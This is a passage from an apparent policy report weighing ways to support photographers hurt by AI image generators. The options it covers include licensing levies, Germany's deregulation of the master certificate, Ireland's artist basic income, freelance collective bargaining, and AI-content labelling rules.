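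The US government has another objection to individual licences. It argues that requiring "paid licensing" would put American companies at a disadvantage, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026). It also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees. Affordability is a reasonable concern if a large archive charges a fixed price, but much less so if the fee is a percentage of revenue. At 2 percent, a company with $1 million in sales would pay $20,000.

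#### Dividing a collective fee

A collecting society has more bargaining power than one photographer because it can refuse access to millions of pictures at once. In the Nordic countries, the law lets some societies license the work of non-members too, unless they opt out. Developers then don't have to find every photographer, but photographers who don't know about the arrangement may never claim their money.

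Peukert and colleagues describe a proposal to divide royalties by Shapley value, a method from game theory. It pays each contributor the average amount their work adds to the total, over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose ten photographers have equally good pictures of sunsets, and a model needs only one of their collections to earn an extra $60. Whoever joins first adds $60 and the others add nothing, so on average each adds $6. If another photographer has the only good pictures of a rare orchid, and those pictures also earn the model an extra $60, that photographer would receive the full $60.

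This would encourage photographers to take pictures that AI developers don't have, but it would do little for those whose work image generators replace most easily. Sunset photographs sell for little because there are so many of them, and they would earn little as training data for the same reason. The calculation would also be very difficult for billions of pictures, so a real society would have to use rough estimates.

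#### What a levy could pay

A government can charge a levy without proving that a developer copied a particular photograph. Many European countries already charge one on devices used for private copying and distribute the money among creators. A government could charge AI companies a levy on their sales in its country, regardless of where they trained their models, which would avoid the problem Getty faced in Britain.

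The amount each photographer received would depend heavily on who was eligible. If a US levy raised $100 million a year and divided it equally among the 145,000 photographers in the government's job count, each would get about $690. If it were instead divided among all 2.3 million people ever approved as Shutterstock contributors, each would get about $43. To pay each of the 145,000 a tenth of an employed photographer's median salary, the levy would have to raise about $650 million a year, and more if it also paid illustrators, writers and musicians.

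Dividing a levy equally would support people who already work as photographers, but they would receive the money whether or not they took new pictures. Paying by the number of pictures would encourage uploads, but some would probably be unlabelled AI images. Dividing the levy in proportion to what photographers earn from human-made work would reward pictures that customers want, but most of the money would go to photographers who were already earning well.

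Paying creators nothing hurts AI developers too, because some creators withhold new work. Peukert and colleagues roughly estimate that opening Unsplash's whole catalog to commercial AI would have halved the rate of new uploads, though most contributors there were unpaid. Photographers who need the income might keep uploading for longer, or leave sooner for a library that pays.

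## What else could policy do for creative workers?

A fee on AI training would do little for photographers whose clients have stopped hiring them. Governments can also limit who sells photographs, pay artists directly, let freelancers bargain together, require labels on AI-generated pictures or support training for workers. The best evidence on photographers concerns the first of these options, because Germany limited entry to the profession and later abolished the limit.

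### Germany's master certificate

Until 2004, a German photographer generally needed a master certificate to open a business. *Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers* (Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon, 2018) puts the cost of the examination at €2,000 to €10,000. Candidates also had to finish an apprenticeship, usually gain some work experience and take about two years of courses. On January 1, 2004, the government dropped the requirement for more than 50 crafts, including photography. It kept the requirement for crafts where poor work could endanger people and for some that trained many apprentices.

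Müller's *Neue Daten zu den Auswirkungen der Teilderegulierung des Handwerks 2004* (2018) tracks the result using the registers of the chambers of crafts. The training figures in the table come from *Zukunft der Handwerksmärkte in NRW*, a 2016 statement by the portrait photographers' association bpp, and *Jahresumfrage Berufsfotografen 2018*, a 2018 trade survey.

| German craft photographers | Before the reform | After the reform |
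|---|---|---|
| Registered businesses | 4,314 (2003) | 23,918 (2016) |
| New registrations in the year | 262 (2003) | 5,022 (2016) |
| New businesses that lasted five years | 70.8% (founded in 2001) | 54.4% (founded in 2007) |
| Apprentices | 2,037 (2003) | 1,390 (2017) |
| Master examinations passed in the year | 84 (2003) | 29 (2014) |

The rule had evidently kept people out. New registrations rose from 262 in 2003 to 1,525 in 2004, and digital cameras can't explain a nearly sixfold rise in one year. Some people may have delayed registering after the government announced the reform in March 2003, but registrations stayed above 1,500 in every later year Müller covers.

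Digital technology probably explains more of the later growth in photography businesses than the end of the entry rule does. Registrations more than tripled between 2004 and 2016, after the rule had gone. Tile layers lost the same requirement on the same day, but their numbers peaked in 2005 and then declined. The photographers' longer growth looks more like the gradual effect of cheaper equipment, online marketing and part-time work. But the growth required both digital technology and the end of the rule. Between 1998 and 2003, when digital cameras were spreading but before the rule ended, the number of registered photography businesses fell from 4,779 to 4,314, according to *Professionelle Fotografie 2019* (2019), another trade survey.

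The government was also subsidizing new businesses at the time, almost 317,000 of all kinds in 2005. Some of the new registrants may already have been working as photographers. German law treats artistic and press photographers as freelancers outside the crafts, and bpp estimated in 2016 that there were about as many of them as registered businesses. The register also includes part-timers and businesses that have closed without reporting it.

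Most studies of Germany's reform use a difference-in-differences comparison with crafts that kept the certificate requirement. This works badly for photographers, because plumbers and hairdressers went through nothing like the switch to digital. Photographers in a neighboring country whose entry rules stayed the same would be a better comparison group. France never required a certificate, and its number of photographers grew by 37 percent in about 15 years, far less than Germany's register did. But the French figure counts people and the German one counts registrations, so only part of the gap can be due to the reform.

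#### What happened to earnings

The average craft photographer's annual turnover fell from about €160,000 in 2003 to just under €69,000 in 2013, according to bpp, which blames part-timers for undercutting full-time businesses. But the average would have fallen just as far if the original 4,314 businesses had kept their turnover and the 12,459 added by 2013 had taken in about €37,500 each. The addition of smaller businesses can't be the whole explanation, because Müller found that photographers' total turnover fell between 2008 and 2015, mainly at the larger businesses.

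Studies of all the deregulated crafts suggest that established workers lost fairly little. Lergetporer and colleagues used social security records to compare employees in these crafts with similar employees in crafts that kept the requirement. Over the following decade, the reform lowered employees' daily earnings by about 2.3 percent on average and raised their unemployment by 0.7 percentage points. The number of businesses tripled, but overall employment did not grow. Social security records leave out the self-employed, but *Cui bono?* (2018) used household survey data up to 2007 and found no large effect on their incomes either.

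This is probably because most newcomers were weak competitors, often one-person businesses that soon closed. Newcomers to photography may have competed harder, since digital cameras both let them enter the field and improved their work. Even so, these results give little reason to think that restoring the certificate would greatly raise photographers' pay.

#### Could Germany bring the rule back?

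Germany restored the requirement for several crafts in 2020, but not for photography. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, the number of photography businesses still grew by 297 in 2025, though more slowly than before, according to Handwerk BW's *Betriebsstatistik 2025*.

Restoring the rule would close the occupation to almost everyone for years. Müller calculates that at most about one photographer passes the master examination for every 100 who register a business. Even bpp rejects a return to the old system. It would prefer a public register of professionals, legal protection for the title "Fotograf" and limits on part-time businesses.

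No rule about who can sell photographs would stop a German hotel from generating its own.

### A basic income for artists

Ireland pays artists directly without restricting the market. It took applications for a pilot in April and May 2022, according to the Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme*, and randomly assigned applicants to receive the money or join a control group. Later differences between the groups should therefore reflect the payment rather than talent or ambition.

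The trial convinced the government to make the scheme permanent in a modified form. The culture minister said in the Irish Government's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026) that the trial had provided "a solid evidence base". The NCFA, which campaigned for the scheme, thanked the control group for showing its "clear impact". Both had a stake in the scheme's success, so their endorsements matter less than the size of its effects on working time, income and well-being.

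The new scheme will pay 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years, followed by a three-month taper. Applications closed on May 12, 2026, and payments were due to begin before the end of the year. According to Hot Press' *New Basic Income for the Arts scheme to kick off* (2026), an artist can receive payments for only three years in every six, and the 2026 budget provides €18.27 million. A full year of payments will cost about €33.8 million (2,000 × €325 × 52), or roughly €101 million over three years, excluding the taper and administration.

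Each artist receives €16,900 a year without having to prove that AI caused a loss. This avoids the main difficulty of a copyright claim, but it is expensive to extend to a whole occupation. The $100 million levy would give every American photographer about $690, but it could pay $16,900 to only about 5,900 people. A scheme for artists may also exclude many of the people most exposed to image generators, since a product photographer may not count as an artist.

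Income support could also lower fees. French photographers already accepted poor terms because they did not want to leave the profession, and a guaranteed €325 a week would let someone accept even less for a commission. A trial like Ireland's would not detect this properly. If recipients pushed down fees for everyone, the control group would earn less too, and the payment would look more effective than it was. A government could measure the effect by paying a larger share of artists in some regions than in others and comparing local fees.

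### Bargaining as a group

Employees can join a union and negotiate a common wage, but freelancers who agree on a minimum fee may be breaking the law. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to allow self-employed to bargain collectively* (2022) explains that EU competition law treats self-employed people as "undertakings". The law bans agreements between undertakings that restrict competition, so photographers who agree on a day rate may be treated as companies fixing a price.

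The European Commission relaxed its approach to collective bargaining by self-employed people in September 2022. According to Hogan Lovells' *Working together*, its guidelines give those who work alone two ways to bargain. If their situation is comparable to that of employees, their agreements fall outside the competition rules. If they are clearly weaker than the client, the rules still apply, but the Commission will not enforce them. Wolters Kluwer's *Rethinking Collective Bargaining for the Self-Employed* notes that the guidelines cover self-employed people in general, not only those who find work through apps.

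Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022), a photographer who works most days for one newspaper, alongside its staff, would seem to have a good case for the exemption from competition law. Freelancers who work for a large retailer might rely on the Commission's promise not to act against their collective agreements. Wedding photographers gain nothing, because the guidelines concern negotiations with undertakings, which don't include couples getting married.

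How much bargaining can raise incomes depends on the client's alternatives. Suppose a publisher commissions 1,000 assignments a year at €300 each, and its freelancers negotiate an increase to €360. Their combined income rises 8 percent if the publisher cuts the number of assignments to 900, but falls 4 percent if it cuts the number to 800. Bargaining therefore suits photographers whose clients need a record of something real, because those clients can't switch to generated pictures.

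Freelancers can bargain over the use of AI as well as fees. A collective agreement could bar clients from using AI to make new versions of a photographer's pictures, or require extra payment for it, like the payment H&M's models receive for their digital twins. A photographer negotiating alone can ask for the same terms but may lose the job to someone who doesn't.

### Labels and provenance records

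Labeling AI-generated ads may help photographers who work in advertising. One field study found that labels cut clicks on these ads by almost a third, so some advertisers might return to photography if they had to disclose their use of AI.

#### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They require developers to embed machine-readable marks in the images their generators produce. Generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to Usercentrics, which sells compliance software. People who publish deepfakes, meaning generated or altered pictures that could pass for a record of real people or events, must label them visibly.

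In June, the European Commission released a voluntary code that explains how companies can comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission has since judged the code adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

Hidden marks in AI images could help photographers who sell through stock libraries. If the marks survive uploading, a library can detect AI images that contributors haven't labeled and let customers filter them out. But someone who runs an open model on a home computer may be able to leave the mark out, and a generic picture of a kitchen might never need a visible label.

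The absence of an AI mark therefore doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph. News and documentary photographers need positive evidence, which a camera can supply by attaching a provenance record when it takes the picture. The EU's marking rules apply to AI systems, so they don't require camera makers to add these records or websites to preserve them. Public bodies could encourage both by asking for provenance records when they buy news pictures or accept photographs as evidence. They would need to make exceptions for photographers with older cameras, or the records would become another barrier to entry.

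#### New York's rules

New York's law is narrower. Since June 9, 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) describes a synthetic performer as a digital figure, made or altered by generative AI or other software, that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026).

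The photographers most likely to benefit are those who shoot models for advertisements. A furniture company can advertise a generated living room without a label, as long as the image contains no generated people. The definition also seems to leave out digital twins like H&M's, because viewers can recognize the real model. A retailer could then avoid both the label and most of the photography by licensing a model's likeness.

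Enforcement may also be weak. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let private parties sue, so a photographer who spots an unlabeled advertisement would probably have to rely on the state. If an advertiser saves $20,000 by generating a campaign instead of shooting it, a $1,000 fine is a small risk, although bad publicity could cost more.

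New York was the first state to pass such a law, and California is considering a similar one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. Federal law might eventually override both. Hilfer (2026) notes in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* that a presidential executive order leaves this question open.

### Training and first jobs

Training makes sense when workers lack a skill that employers want, but it helps less when pay has fallen because so many people can do the job. Suppose 50 photographers in a region share 500 corporate video jobs a year, or ten each. If a government course teaches video to 50 more, the average falls to five unless companies order more videos. The newly trained photographers gain, but largely at the expense of those who already made videos.

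Few German photographers think formal training brings in clients. In *Professionelle Fotografie 2019*, 12 percent said a photographer's training was important or very important for getting a booking, and 11 percent thought a craft apprenticeship led to good prospects in photography. Apprentices earned as little as €250 a month in their first year.

Asked about their biggest mistake when starting out, 28 percent of photographers said they had not assisted other photographers enough, and many others said they had charged too little. Assistants gain practical experience by seeing how an experienced photographer calms a nervous client or prices a difficult job, which is hard to learn from software or a video. Image generators also don't replace these skills.

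But few photographers can offer a beginner much work. In the same survey, 81 percent had never trained an apprentice and only 3 percent were training one. The growth of one-person businesses may have made this worse. Müller reports that in Munich and Upper Bavaria, businesses founded since 2004 made up 86 percent of all businesses in the deregulated crafts but only 36 percent of those that took on new apprentices in 2016.

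The number of photography apprenticeships fell by about a third between 2003 and 2017, but the reform was not the main reason. Apprenticeships in crafts that had kept the master certificate fell almost as much, dropping 27 percent by 2016. Young people were losing interest in craft apprenticeships generally.

Germany has since updated the apprenticeship. The new rules, published in the official law gazette in February 2025, include digital work, communication and cooperation, and legal requirements (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). A better curriculum may make apprentices more employable, but it doesn't create places for them.

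A government could pay part of an assistant's wage to replace the simple jobs on which beginners used to learn. Several freelancers could share one assistant, since few have enough work to employ someone full time. Photographers might, however, claim the subsidy for assistants they would have hired anyway. If more people applied than the program could fund, a lottery like Ireland's would allow a fair test of the subsidy. Three years later, officials could compare the winners' and losers' incomes and how many in each group still worked as photographers.

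### Better statistics

Governments can't judge any of these programs well if they don't know what photographers earn. Employer surveys miss most photographers, and other sources can give very different answers. In Germany's deregulated crafts, chamber registers show about seven times as many new businesses in 2009 as in 2003. Müller contrasts this with the economist Rostam-Afschar's estimate, based on a household survey, of a 40 percent rise between 2002 and 2009. The estimates differ partly because Rostam-Afschar tried to remove other influences.

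A price index would be especially useful. Statistical agencies could ask the same photographers each year what they charge for a fixed set of assignments, such as a six-hour wedding, a day of company portraits and 20 product pictures on a white background. Because the assignments would stay the same, a fall in the index would mean prices had dropped, not that more beginners were doing small jobs. The agencies would also need to ask how many assignments the photographers sold, since image generators can reduce orders without lowering prices.

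Tax offices could also publish how many people report any income from photography, including from second jobs, broken down by income and years in business. Statistical agencies should count illustrators separately from painters and sculptors.

Stock libraries already know which files contributors have labeled as AI-generated. If they reported sales and royalties separately for AI images and human-made ones, researchers could see how much buyers spend on each. The libraries could report totals, so no contributor would have to disclose their own sales.

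### Buyers and newcomers

Some of these measures would raise photographers' incomes by making pictures more expensive. Suppose 1,000 couples each pay €1,500 for wedding photographs, and a new entry rule raises the price to €2,000. If 900 couples still hire a photographer, photographers take in €300,000 more in total. Those 900 couples together pay €450,000 more, and the other 100 have to rely on their guests for pictures. People the rule keeps out of the trade also lose their income from it.

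Income support does not change prices, and it spreads the cost across taxpayers. Sharing the cost is easier to justify when many people benefit from cheap pictures, including small charities and shops that could not have afforded an agency's prices. Labels also leave the cheaper option available, and they help buyers who want a photograph find one.

Newcomers are harder to protect because they have no association to speak for them before they start. Müller reports that foreign nationals' share of owners in Hamburg's deregulated crafts rose from 33 percent in 2005 to 46 percent in 2015, and thinks the master certificate had been a high barrier for many migrants. Many of today's established photographers also started without the certificate. Among German photographers who answered a 2017 survey and had founded their businesses since 2004, only 22 percent had passed the master examination.
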